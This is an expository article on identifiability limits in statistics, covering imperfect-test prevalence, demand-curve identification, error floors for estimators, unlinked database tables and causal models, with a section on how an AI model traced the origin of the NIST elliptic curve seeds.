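# Identifiability limits on learning from observational data and proxy metrics

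## What it means for data to leave a question open

Identification, in statistics and economics, is the study of which questions a given kind of data could answer if the supply of data were unlimited. Some questions would remain open even then, because two explanations can give every possible set of records the same probability but imply different answers. More records of the same kind would not help decide between them. In *A general theory of identification*, Basse and Bojinov (2020) distinguish statistical inference, which explains "how" to learn from data, from identification, which explains "what" anyone can learn from it.

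Economists first developed most of the theory, but the same difficulty occurs in medicine, genetics and machine learning. Philosophers of science call it the underdetermination of theory by evidence. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, connects the two literatures. He cites John Stuart Mill, who saw no reason to believe a hypothesis merely because it accounts for all the known phenomena, since a conflicting hypothesis sometimes accounts for them about as well.

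### One test result, two prevalences

Suppose a health authority tests a large random sample of people for an infection, once each, and 14% of the results come back positive. The authority wants the prevalence, meaning the share of the population that is infected. Tests make mistakes, so 14% is not yet the answer. Two numbers describe the mistakes: sensitivity is the probability that an infected person tests positive, and specificity is the probability that an uninfected person tests negative. Write π for prevalence, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. The share of positive results is then, as *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* sets out,

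P(positive) = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π).

The first term counts infected people whom the test catches, the second counts false alarms. Here are two ways to arrive at 14%.

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 5% | 10% |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 90% each | 95% each |
| Infected people testing positive, per 1,000 tested | 45 | 95 |
| Uninfected people testing positive, per 1,000 tested | 95 | 45 |
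| All positives, per 1,000 tested | 140 | 140 |

About two thirds of the positives are false alarms under A, compared with about one third under B. The authority's results are only a list of positives and negatives, and under either hypothesis each entry has a 14% chance of being positive, regardless of the other entries. Any particular list is therefore equally probable under A and B, whether it contains a hundred tests or ten million. More tests would let the authority estimate the 14% more precisely but would not help it choose between 5% and 10%.

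Knowing the test's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) from outside the survey would determine the prevalence, π. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* solves the equation for π to get the Rogan-Gladen estimator, π = (P(positive) + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1). If 14% of tests are positive, the estimated prevalence is 5% when sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and 10% when both are 95%. These accuracies usually come from a validation study on people whose infection status is already known, which has sampling error of its own. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* (2020) shows that while sensitivity and specificity remain uncertain, the confidence interval for prevalence does not shrink to zero, however large the prevalence survey. Its review of COVID-19 antibody surveys found many with low positive rates that did not adjust for test performance.

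Testing each person twice would also help. If the test's errors are independent from one occasion to the next, 5% of people test positive both times under A and 9.25% under B, and a moderate sample is enough to tell these apart. *Posterior-based proposals for speeding up Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) gives the general requirement that inference needs at least two independent results per person when the test's accuracy is unknown and no reference test establishes who is infected. Two results may still be too few, because repeating one test yields only two free proportions (positive twice and positive once) for three unknowns (prevalence, sensitivity and specificity). Repeating the test therefore identifies the prevalence here only if we also assume, as A and B both do, that sensitivity equals specificity and that the test does better than chance.

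### The terms

Here, a hypothesis s is a complete account of how the data arise, and S is the set of hypotheses that the assumptions allow. In the example, s is the triple (π, Se, Sp). The target t(s) is the quantity or answer the learner is supposed to find, which in the example is π. The observation regime d specifies what gets measured, on whom, and under whose choices. The authority's regime was one test per person in a random sample.

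A hypothesis and a regime together fix a probability distribution for the data, written P_s, with the regime left out of the notation as long as it doesn't change. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, build their account on the fact that the target depends only on the hypothesis, while the distribution of the data depends on both the hypothesis and the regime. For example, testing each person a second time doesn't change the prevalence, but it does change what we can learn about the prevalence from the records.

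Hypotheses s1 and s2 are observationally equivalent under a regime if P_s1 = P_s2. The equality covers the whole distribution of the data, so no statistic computed from the records, however clever, can behave differently under the two. A target is identified if it has the same value under all observationally equivalent hypotheses that the assumptions allow:

t is identified if, for every s1 and s2 in S, P_s1 = P_s2 implies t(s1) = t(s2).

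A single pair like A and B is enough to make the implication false. The definition requires the data to determine only t, not everything about s. In the example, the share of people who would test positive is identified, even though the prevalence is not.

When a target is not identified, the data may still rule out some of its values. The identified set, {t(s) : s in S and P_s = P}, contains the values that remain possible when the distribution of the data, P, is fully known. If it contains a single value, the data and assumptions together determine the target. With no assumption about the test, the identified set for prevalence runs from 0 to 100%, because a worthless test that comes back positive for 14% of the infected and 14% of the uninfected would fit the records at any prevalence. Assuming that sensitivity and specificity both lie between 90% and 100% shrinks the set to roughly 4.4%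 to 15.6%, without any new tests.

A hidden variable, such as each person's infection status, influences the data but is not recorded. If h stands for its possible values and x for the data, then P_s(x) = Σ_h P_s(h) P_s(x | h). P_s(x) is an average of the conditional distributions P_s(x | h), weighted by P_s(h). Different weights and conditional distributions can produce the same average, which is how A and B give the same distribution of x.

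A proxy metric is a measurable quantity m(x) used in place of an unmeasured target t(s). The 14% becomes a proxy when someone reports it as the prevalence. A proxy can predict well and still mislead. *Position* (McCormick, 2026) gives the example of miasma, the theory that bad air causes disease. Foul smells and poor drainage did predict epidemics, and sanitary reforms based on the theory often improved health. But sewage and bad housing also exposed people to germs, so the same correlations fitted both miasma theory and germ theory. Researchers told the two apart by comparing water sources and culturing the organisms in laboratories.

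### Price, quantity and the two curves

The textbook case, estimating a demand curve from market records, is older than the terminology. A demand curve gives the quantity that buyers would take at each price, and a supply curve gives the quantity that sellers would offer. Market records contain only a price and a quantity for each week, the point where that week's two curves crossed. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, traces recognition of the problem to Philip Wright, who pointed out in 1915 that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was a supply curve, revealed as demand moved along it. Working (1927), in *What Do Statistical "Demand Curves" Show?*, concluded more generally that whether a fitted curve comes close to demand or to supply depends on which of the two varies more.

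When both demand and supply vary, the cloud of points need not resemble either curve. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, showed why with a prankster who knows the true equations. As a numerical illustration, suppose demand is q = 10 − p + u and supply is q = 2 + p + v, where p is price, q is quantity, and u and v are unrecorded weekly shifts that average zero. The prankster adds two thirds of the demand equation to one third of the supply equation and presents the result, q = 7⅓ − ⅓p + u′, as the demand equation. Two fifths of demand plus three fifths of supply gives a false supply equation, q = 5.2 + 0.2p + v′. The false demand curve still slopes down and the false supply curve still slopes up. Every week that satisfies the true pair also satisfies the false pair, so no amount of market data can show which pair is true, even though buyers respond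 to price three times as strongly in the true pair as in the false one.

Koopmans showed how rainfall could make the demand equation identifiable. He assumed that rain affects the harvest, and so supply, but has no place in the demand equation and is independent of the unrecorded shifts. Any mixture of the two equations then includes rain, so it can't be mistaken for the demand equation. A mixture can still be mistaken for the supply equation unless some variable, such as consumers' income, enters demand alone. Rain must also actually affect supply; otherwise, the records are as uninformative as before. Sometimes only part of an equation can be identified. In another of Koopmans's examples, buyers respond to this year's income and last year's, and supply has no variable of its own. The records then determine the relative weight of the two incomes but not the buyers' response to price.

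Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, turned such examples into the general definition used above. They also saw that, because a target is identified only relative to a set of assumptions, researchers can always make it identifiable by assuming more, and may be tempted to. They held that assumptions should come from prior knowledge of the subject, and possibly from simplicity, but never from the wish to make a favourite quantity identifiable.

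### Seeing a price and setting one

The weekly market records are observational data because the person learning from them set none of the variables. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside, which differs from seeing it take that value. E(q | p = 7) is the average quantity in weeks when the price happened to reach 7. Demand may have surged in many of those weeks, so buyers took a lot despite the price. E(q | do(p = 7)) is the average quantity buyers would want if a regulator fixed the price at 7, whatever the state of demand. This second average is 3 under the true demand equation and 5 under the prankster's. A few weeks of fixed prices could therefore reveal that the prankster's equation is false, which no number of ordinary weeks would do. Randomised treatment works on the same principle. Lewbel notes that if a coin flip decides who gets a treatment, the average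 effect is the difference in mean outcome between treated and untreated people.

Gregor Mendel's pea experiments were interventions too, since Mendel chose which plants to cross. Crossing the hybrids of a round-yellow and a wrinkled-green line gives four types of offspring in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel's rule of inheritance predicts that ratio, but so does a rule without inheritance, in which shape and colour each independently show the dominant trait with probability 3/4, whatever the parents. The two rules make different predictions when a hybrid is crossed with a wrinkled-green plant. Mendel's rule predicts equal numbers of the four types, while the other still predicts 9:3:3:1.

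McCormick trained small neural networks on simulated offspring of the hybrid cross, in 60 runs with different random starts, and then used them to predict the results of the cross with the wrinkled-green plant. Among runs that predicted held-out data almost equally well, the four predicted probabilities differed from the group's average by a total of 0.095. With labelled data from further crosses, the total fell to 0.029, as expected, since those crosses included the one being predicted. The earlier disagreement is more interesting because it was barely detectable from the scores on the available data.

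### Too few data, a poor model, or an unidentified target

A learner can be wrong for three different reasons, and a remedy for one does not fix the others. The first is too little data, which more tests fix. If the authority runs 100 tests, an observed positive rate of 14% is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 7% to 21%. With 10,000 tests, the range narrows to about 13.3% to 14.7%.

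Suppose now that the positive rate rises until age 40 and then falls, and an analyst fits a straight line to it. More tests will make the estimate of the line more precise, but the line will still be wrong because it can't represent both the rise and the fall. A model flexible enough to represent the pattern can also miss it if it is fitted badly. Comparing the model's predictions with new results reveals the error, and a more flexible or better-fitted model corrects it.

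The prevalence is different because hypotheses A and B predict new results equally well. A larger model would not help, since there is no lack of fit to correct. Sosa and Betancourt prove that no estimator, however much computing power it uses, can converge on the right answer under both hypotheses. *Identifiability of Relational Queries in Multi-View Pretraining* (2026) calls this kind of obstruction "structural, not statistical". Overcoming it requires a different observation regime or a further assumption. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, drew the same distinction for social research, where larger samples would sharpen existing inferences but not permit new kinds.

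An unidentified target can look like a problem with the model. Suppose the authority tests only people aged 20 to 60 and then wants the positive rate at age 80. Two curves may agree perfectly up to 60 and diverge afterwards. Manski's treatment of extrapolation explains that testing can detect a curve's failure where there are data, but failure where there are none is "inherently not detectable" without new sampling.

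Even when a quantity is identified, the data may not give a usable estimate of it. *What can be estimated?* (2019) argues that identifiability is an inadequate stand-in for what data can be used to estimate, since estimators of an identified quantity may be unstable. The prevalence formula gives a mild example when a test is known to have sensitivity and specificity of 51%. The denominator Se + Sp − 1 is 0.02, so the prevalence is identified, but every error of one percentage point in the positive rate becomes an error of 50 points in the prevalence. Ten thousand tests would leave a typical error of about 25 points. More data reduce this error very slowly, and they don't help at all if sensitivity and specificity are exactly 50%, because the denominator is then zero.

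*Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026), an audit of large pre-trained forecasting models, includes an experiment that distinguishes poor use of data from non-identification, where the data do not determine the answer. The experiment used pairs of simulated systems in which two variables, X and Y, had matching averages, variances and covariances, but the effect of X on Y was 1 in one system and 0.5, 0.25 or 0 in the other. In one version of the task, the supplied data did not determine the effect, so giving both systems the same answer was correct. Least squares, the standard method of fitting a line, recovered −1% of the difference between the paired systems. Two forecasting models, Chronos-2 and TiRex-2, recovered 2 to 17% and 5 to 6% respectively. In another version, the data did determine the effect, and least squares recovered the whole difference, while Chronos-2 recovered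 75% and TiRex-2 34%. These shortfalls are failures of the models, because least squares found the answer in the same data.

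## What more data, compute and model capacity can and cannot fix

Least squares could outperform the two forecasting models because the data contained enough information to determine the answer. When data don't, a short proof shows that there is a limit to how well any method can do.

### Two hypotheses, one distribution

McCormick proves a lower limit on the errors of any estimator when two observationally equivalent hypotheses, s1 and s2, have different targets, θ1 and θ2. An estimator is any rule that turns n records into an answer, whether it is a formula, a neural network with a trillion parameters or an ensemble of such networks. The rule may also use randomness.

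Since P_s1 = P_s2, a dataset of n records has the same distribution whichever hypothesis is true. The estimator has only the dataset to work from, so its answers have the same distribution too. Let p1 be the probability that it answers θ1, and p2 the probability that it answers θ2. It can't give both answers at once, so p1 + p2 ≤ 1. Its probability of error is 1 − p1 if s1 is true and 1 − p2 if s2 is true. Those two numbers add up to at least 1, so the larger is at least 1/2:

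max(1 − p1, 1 − p2) ≥ 1/2.

The size of the dataset plays no part in the argument, so the floor is the same for ten records and ten billion.

In the infection survey, hypothesis A put the prevalence at 5% and hypothesis B at 10%. An estimator that always answers 5% is never wrong under A and always wrong under B. One that chooses between the two by tossing a fair coin is wrong half the time under each, and no estimator has a better worst case. Neither estimator uses the survey data. The 50% floor applies only to the worst case, so someone who answers 5% may well be right, but the test results can't be their reason for preferring 5% to 10%.

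Numerical estimates are rarely exactly right, so Sosa and Betancourt prove a version for estimates that only have to come close. An estimator is consistent if its chance of landing within any chosen distance of the truth approaches 1 as the data grow. For a distance of two percentage points, an estimator that was consistent under both hypotheses would, given enough data, almost always land between 3% and 7%, and also almost always land between 8% and 12%, on data with the same distribution. The two ranges don't overlap, so the two probabilities add up to at most 1 and can't both approach 1.

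The same reasoning sets a minimum on the average error. Any estimate's distances from 5% and 10% add up to at least five percentage points, so the average error is at least 2.5 points under at least one of the hypotheses. An estimator that always reports 7.5% achieves this minimum. If k equivalent hypotheses all give different answers, an estimator's probabilities of reporting each answer add up to at most 1, so it reports at least one of them with probability no more than 1/k. If that answer is correct, the estimator is wrong with probability at least 1 − 1/k, which is 90% for ten hypotheses.

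This holds only if the two distributions are exactly equal. If hypothesis B implied 14.5% positive tests instead of 14%, about 77,000 tests would be enough to choose between A and B with roughly a 2% chance of error, and further tests would soon make that chance negligible. Enough data can reveal a small difference between the distributions, but if there is no difference, the chance of error stays at one half however many tests are run.

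McCormick considers the reply that ensembles and calibration address this kind of uncertainty. An ensemble is a set of separately trained models whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty, and a forecaster is calibrated if events given a 14% chance happen 14% of the time. Both methods concern predictions of further data from the same source. In the survey, "a 14% chance of testing positive" is a perfectly calibrated forecast for the next person under both A and B, and every member of a good ensemble would give it. If the models estimated prevalence instead, they might disagree, which would be a useful warning, but they might also agree on 5% because they were all built the same way.

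### Where a Bayesian stops learning

Bayesian inference starts from a probability for each hypothesis, the prior, and revises it in proportion to how probable each hypothesis makes the data. For A and B,

odds of A to B after the data = odds before the data × P_A(data) / P_B(data).

The ratio on the right is 1 for every possible dataset, so the data never change the odds. Someone who starts with even odds keeps them, and their average estimate of the prevalence stays at 7.5% however many test results they see.

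Data can still help distinguish other hypotheses. Suppose we add a hypothesis C, under which prevalence is 20% and the test is 95% sensitive and 95% specific, so 23% of results would be positive. Suppose also that A, B and C have equal prior probabilities and that exactly 14% of tests come back positive.

| Number of tests | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average prevalence |
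|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 11.7% |
| 100 | 48.1% | 48.1% | 3.7% | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% | below one in 100 billion | 7.5% |
| 10 million | 50% | 50% | effectively zero | 7.5% |

The data quickly rule out C, but more data can't distinguish between the remaining hypotheses. In general, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses that imply the true distribution of the data, and their relative weights stay the same as in the prior. The average estimate is therefore the prior-weighted average of those hypotheses' answers. The spread also stops shrinking, and here the standard deviation of the prevalence stays at 2.5 points.

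More data does not remove the difference between priors here, as statisticians often expect it to. A colleague who began with odds of four to one in favour of A would arrive at 6% after the same ten million tests and stay there, 1.5 points below the person who began with even odds. If the colleague's odds came from good outside knowledge, 6% is the better estimate, and betting on A would be right 80% of the time. That advantage comes entirely from the outside knowledge, and it is compatible with the floor of 1/2, which applies to the worst case.

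The estimate of 7.5% is also odd to report by itself. It minimises the expected squared error, but if A and B are the only possibilities left, it is certainly wrong. McCormick warns that a single calibrated interval can mislead in such cases by suggesting that more data or better parameter estimates would narrow it. Reporting that the true value is either 5% or 10%, and that the survey can't determine which, would show the authority that it next needs to find out how accurate the test is.

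### Two tables with no common key

Medical tests involve chance, but the same obstacle arises in databases with no randomness or measurement error. In *Identifiability of Relational Queries in Multi-View Pretraining*, Thapa and Hernández describe a company with a billing table and a support table. Billing lists customers by email address and records whether each has an overdue invoice. Support lists customers by an internal code and records the severity of each customer's ticket. A manager wants to know whether any customer with an overdue invoice also has a high-severity ticket.

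Suppose there are two customers. Billing lists them as a@x, who is overdue, and b@x, who is not. Support lists them as C1, who has a high-severity ticket, and C2, who has a low-severity one. The billing records can be matched to the support records in two ways.

| | Invoice overdue | Ticket if a@x is C1 | Ticket if a@x is C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a@x | yes | high severity | low severity |
| b@x | no | low severity | high severity |
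| Any customer with both problems? | | yes | no |

Both tables are complete and correct, and they are identical under the two matchings. A program that reads only these tables must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Thapa and Hernández derive the floor of 1/2 from this and verify the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. A third table, from human resources, fixes the problem by linking each email address to a code. Once it shows that a@x is C1, the answer is yes.

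Adding customers without the third table would not remove the difficulty. Suppose there are 100 customers with one invoice and one ticket each, and 60 have overdue invoices and 50 have high-severity tickets. At least 10 customers must have both problems, because 60 plus 50 exceeds the number of customers by 10, and at most 50 can. The manager can therefore answer the original yes-or-no question, but can't narrow the number down further than 10 to 50. With a hundred million customers in the same proportions, the range would still be 10% to 50%.

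Thapa and Hernández's algorithm, CheckCert, checks whether the available tables and links determine the answer to a query. For each table, it starts with the table's columns, adds any column that a linking rule determines from those already included, and repeats until there is nothing to add. Then it breaks the query into parts and checks whether each part fits inside one of the enlarged sets of columns. The manager's query has two parts. One needs the customer code and the overdue flag, and the other needs the code and the severity. The check fails without the human-resources table because no set contains both the code and the overdue flag. When that table is added, the email address determines the code, so the check succeeds.

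Each part has to fit inside a single set because having all the columns separately is not enough. For example, a table with the rows (0,0) and (1,1) has the same values in each column as a table with the rows (0,1) and (1,0), but only the first table has a row with two equal entries.

Passing the check guarantees that the answer is determined, but failing it doesn't prove the answer is undetermined, since other restrictions might still rule out every conflicting pair of databases. Thapa and Hernández compared the check with an exhaustive search on 841 simple yes-or-no queries over one-row databases. All 353 queries that passed had consistent answers, and for each of the 488 that failed, the search found two databases with the same visible contents and different answers. The check took less than a millisecond even for databases with hundreds of columns and a thousand linking rules.

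They also trained classifiers, using artificial databases and real collections of matched records instead of the billing tables. They scored the classifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on "yes" cases and on "no" cases, so a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 0.50. Three of the classifiers were a small neural network, a transformer designed for sets of items, and a logistic regression. Their scores on the real collections were as follows.

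| Matched records | Determined question | Score | Undetermined question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11,800 papers in two bibliographies | Publisher | 1.00 | Large team of authors? | 0.50 |
| 1,046 products on Amazon and Google | Catalogue segment | 1.00 | Price of $50 or more? | 0.50–0.52 |
| 110 restaurants in two guides | Segment | 0.69–1.00 | Type of cuisine | 0.52–0.54 |

In another collection of papers, where a rule linked each paper to its number of authors, the same three classifiers scored 1.00 on the question about large teams. The question was no easier there, but in the first collection the two bibliographies kept separate author lists with nothing to reconcile them.

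On the artificial databases, more training data did not improve scores on the undetermined queries. Every classifier stayed within 0.03 of 0.50 with 1,000, 5,000 and 50,000 training examples. Thapa and Hernández also took one query and added, one at a time, the four linking rules it needed. With zero or one rule, all the classifiers scored about 0.50. With all four, the neural network and the transformer scored 1.00, a network that passes messages between linked columns scored 0.98, and a design that uses the linking rules directly scored 0.82.

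However, a score of 0.50 doesn't prove that a question is unanswerable. Logistic regression scored above 0.50 with two or three rules in place, by exploiting correlations, but fell back to 0.50 with all four, even though the answer was then fully determined. It works on averages over rows, and this answer depended on particular rows. On the real collections, the message-passing network and the rule-based design scored 0.50 even on the determined questions, because those tiny databases contained nothing for them to aggregate. The theorem also allows scores above 0.50 on an undetermined question. It bounds the error in the worse of two matched cases, so a classifier can still beat chance on average if the hidden answer correlates with something visible. The near-chance scores on prices and cuisines mean that these classifiers found little correlation of this kind to use.

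### Capacity, thin data and missing data

Capacity matters when the data determine the answer. Thapa and Hernández prove that a predictor that compresses the evidence into k bits can always be right about a query with m possible answers only if k is at least log₂ m. A query with 1,000 possible answers therefore needs at least 10 bits. A predictor with fewer bits will get some answers wrong however long it trains, but a larger model can fix this.

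When the data don't determine the target, extra model capacity can increase the number of wrong answers that fit. Suppose a dataset contains two variables, x1 and x2, that are always equal. A linear model fits equally well however the weight is divided between them, so the data don't determine how much of the outcome to credit to each. A more flexible model can fit the data in other ways too. McCormick's proof takes any function f that fits the data and adds a smooth bump that is zero everywhere the data can lie, which here is the line x1 = x2. The new function makes the same predictions as f for every record the source can produce, but different ones if x2 changes while x1 stays fixed. A richer class of models contains more such functions.

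Thin data is easy to mistake for this situation, and McCormick comes close to doing so in one simulation. The outcome was sin(x1) + 0.1·x2 plus a little noise, where x2 was x1 plus separate noise, and 18 other variables had no effect on the outcome. McCormick trained 22 models of three types on 2,000 records, with different random starts. All predicted new records about equally well, with mean squared errors of roughly 0.003 to 0.005, but their predictions diverged when McCormick moved x2 from −3 to 3 and kept everything else fixed.

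McCormick attributes the divergence between the models to underdetermination given the variables and the models' flexibility. But x2 was only a near copy of x1, and its own noise makes its effect possible to estimate. A regression that allows any smooth curve in x1 and a straight-line effect of x2 would recover that effect, 0.1, to within about 0.015 from the same 2,000 records. The models do disagree, and trusting any one of them is risky, but a better-chosen model would remove much of the disagreement. The effect would be impossible to recover with any amount of data only if x2 were an exact copy of x1. The far end of McCormick's test is closer to that case, because a gap of 3 between x1 and x2 is 20 standard deviations of the noise. No realistic dataset would contain such a record, so the prediction there depends on assuming that the effect of x2 remains linear.

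### An answer that was in the records

Sosa and Betancourt accept that computing power reduces numerical, optimisation and search errors. Optimisation error means failing to find the settings that make a given model fit best. Search error means failing to try the right explanation, which can last for decades.

Many digital signatures depend on elliptic curves, equations whose points can be combined in a way that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of these curves in 2000. Each came with a seed, a 160-bit number that a hash function scrambles to produce one of the curve's coefficients. The scrambling prevents a designer from choosing the coefficient directly, but a designer could still try many seeds and keep one that gives a weak curve. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds and, according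 to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), did not explain where they came from.

According to the best available account, Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had hashed a joke sentence about giving "Bob and Jerry" a raise and later forgotten the wording. People tried and failed to guess the sentence. Solinas died in 2023, and the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for the answer the same year. By then, it could easily have seemed that the question could never be settled from the surviving records.

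In October 2026 an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude worked out where the NIST elliptic curve seeds came from in under 30 minutes. The employee who posed the problem had not mentioned the joke sentence, according to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*. Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, describes the search. Claude guessed that the seeds came from a random-number generator of the kind supplied with programming tools in the 1990s, and wrote a program to look for its traces. In some of the seeds, every 32-bit block began with a zero. This would happen by chance about once in 5,810 times, but one common generator always produces it. That generator multiplies its current state by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the remainder, so it can run backwards as easily as forwards. For the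 most widely used curves, fewer of the generator's bits survived in the seeds, and Claude recovered the generator's internal state with a standard technique called lattice reduction. Running the generator back to its start gave clock times between May 1997 and April 1998.

*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes checking the result by rewriting the procedure. The program starts the generator from the current time in seconds, draws 20 bytes as a candidate seed, and rejects the candidate if the resulting curve is unsuitable. When the program is started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, its 1,842nd candidate is the published seed of P-256, the curve used to secure much of the web.

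No new evidence was needed, because the seeds had been public since 2000. The two explanations were never observationally equivalent, because they give those seeds very different probabilities. A hashed sentence would look like a random 160-bit string. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so even with 10,000 candidates from each second, the generator can produce fewer than a trillion strings. Several of the published seeds are among those strings, and the chance of that for a random string is less than one in 10³⁶. Years of failed guessing had shown only that people were looking in the wrong place. Showing that the question was unanswerable would have required two observationally equivalent explanations, like A and B.

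About half of the candidates that Valsorda's reconstruction accepts never appeared in the standards, and neither Valsorda nor Anthropic's team found a rule that explains which ones the NSA skipped. There might be such a rule, or the NSA might have skipped them because of a bug in the original software that left no other trace.

The seeds also can't rule out that somebody tried many starting times and kept a convenient one, but they limit how many options that person had. Valsorda counts the first 16 suitable candidates from every second of 1997 and 1998, which comes to about a billion options, or "barely 30 bits of freedom". Two cryptographers had proposed a method of planting a weak curve that needed 70 bits, about a trillion times as many options. A billion is too few for that method, so it can be ruled out even though nobody can recover what the programmer intended.

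### Whether scale selects the true hypothesis

The proofs above concern more data of the same kind, but large datasets come from many places and periods and may contain records that tell the hypotheses apart. McCormick discusses this argument for scaling and calls it partly right. Larger datasets help when they add new environments, interventions or measurements closer to the hidden causes. In that case, scaling has changed the observation regime, and McCormick asks researchers to say what changed and to test whether it helps.

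In the infection survey, such a change has to distinguish A from B. Suppose the authority surveys another town with the same test, and 30% of results are positive. The town's prevalence is 25% if the test is 90% sensitive and specific, as in A, and about 27.8% if it is 95% sensitive and specific, as in B. Both accounts of the test still fit because the second town's prevalence is also unknown, so the authority is no closer to knowing the prevalence in the first.

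Suppose that 7% of results are positive in a third town. A test with 90% specificity gives false alarms to 10% of uninfected people, so it could not produce a rate as low as 7% in any town. Hypothesis A is therefore false, and if B is the only alternative, the prevalence in the first town is 10%. The third town helps even if B is not the only alternative. When sensitivity and specificity were assumed only to lie between 90% and 100%, the prevalence in the first town could be anywhere from roughly 4.4% to 15.6%. The 7% rate in the third town means that specificity is at least 93%, which raises the lower end to about 7.5%. This improvement depends on the test performing equally well in all three towns, which the authority would have to assume or check.

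A hundred more towns like the second would not have helped distinguish A from B, but one town like the third was enough, even if it had the fewest tests of all. A dataset collected from everywhere is more likely to include such a town by chance, which is a good reason to collect data broadly. But broad data doesn't guarantee an answer to a particular question, because there may be no town where the infection is rare enough.

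Text collections can include, for example, the manufacturer's report of a validation study, which is more useful than data from another town. A language model trained on that report has information from people whose infection status was already known, so it is no longer limited to the survey data, even though it didn't conduct the study. Similarly, a reader who has never set a price can use a regulator's records of fixed prices to refute the prankster's demand curve.

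In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen and colleagues trained agents only to imitate an expert that experimented on its surroundings. When the agents could later act for themselves, they ran their own experiments and used causal links that had never appeared in their training data. This is good evidence that a passively trained system can learn how to investigate causes. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the training data included the expert's interventions and the agents then carried out new ones.

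AlphaFold2, which predicts protein shapes from their sequences, is McCormick's example of a complex model that had the right data. Its training set included experimentally determined protein structures, and its developers tested it on structures withheld from training. The model's size helped it use this information. A model can still fall short when it has the decisive records, as Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 did, but more capacity or better training might close that kind of gap.

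Whether more data would help therefore depends on what the added data contain, and this can be settled for a given question. Anyone who expects more data to decide between two hypotheses should be able to name a kind of record that would be more likely under one than the other. McCormick's claim that observational data usually leave mechanisms undetermined is harder to assess, because it depends on how often broad datasets contain such records, and McCormick offers simulations and historical cases rather than a count. McCormick acknowledges that the position would be weaker if, in some class of observational settings, researchers could reliably distinguish or tightly bound mechanisms without intervening.

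Processing can remove the information that makes data decisive. Suppose the authority runs the same number of tests in each of the three towns, merges the results into one file and deletes the column with the towns' names. The overall positive rate is 17%. A test with 90% accuracy and a combined prevalence of 8.75% would fit the file perfectly, and so would a test with 95% accuracy and a prevalence of about 13.3%. The file has three times as many records as the original survey, including those from the third town that refuted hypothesis A, but nobody can use them to refute it without the towns' names.

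## Hidden common causes and the effects of interventions

In the infection survey, the missing information was the test's accuracy. When researchers estimate the effect of an intervention, they often lack information about a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people whether they take a certain supplement and, a year later, whether they are well.

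| | Well | Unwell |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the supplement | 400 | 100 |
| Does not take it | 100 | 400 |

X = 1 means that a person takes the supplement, and Y = 1 means that they are well. In one account of the table, X is a fair coin and Y copies X 80% of the time. In another, X always copies a hidden fair coin U (say, whether the person looks after their health), and Y copies U 80% of the time. Both accounts give the four cells the probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, so they are observationally equivalent.

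Now suppose everybody has to take the supplement. In the first account, Y still copies X, so 80% of people are well. In the second, Y still copies U, which is still 1 for only half of them, so the share who are well is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is therefore 0.8 in the first account and 0.5 in the second, and surveying more people would not help decide which is correct.

### Structural causal models and the causal hierarchy

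A structural causal model writes down such an account exactly. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four components:

- background variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- the variables of interest;
- a function for each variable of interest, which computes its value from background variables and other variables of interest;
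- a probability distribution for the background variables.

In the first account, X = E, where E is a fair coin, and Y copies X. In the second, X = U and Y copies U. In both, a noise variable N equals 1 in 20% of cases and flips Y when it does. The intervention do(X = 1) replaces the equation for X with X = 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. *The Foundations of Causal Inference* (Pearl, 2010) presents these models as a generalisation of the equations that econometricians used in the 1950s and 1960s.

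A complete model determines the answers to questions at three levels, which Bareinboim and colleagues call seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers the distribution of the records, and doing covers the distributions under interventions. Imagining covers counterfactuals, such as whether a person who took a drug and recovered would have recovered without it. Even experiments can leave counterfactual questions open. Suppose the recovery rate is 50% both with the drug and without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill and prevent the recovery of everyone else. Every trial that assigns the drug gives the same results in both cases.

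The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues generalizes this. For almost every structural causal model, some other model has the same distributions at one level of the causal hierarchy but different ones at the next level up. The exceptions have measure zero, just as a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly 1/2. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that the step from observation to intervention has no exceptions, so the distribution of the records never determines all the interventional distributions without added assumptions.

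The second account of the supplement survey suggests why. For any table, we can imagine a hidden variable that sets every column at once, with each row drawn at random from the true distribution. This model fits perfectly, and in it no column affects any other. But the theorem allows every possible model as a rival, so it may not apply when we can rule some out. If we know that people chose the supplement by tossing a coin, we can discard the second account and determine the effect from the survey.

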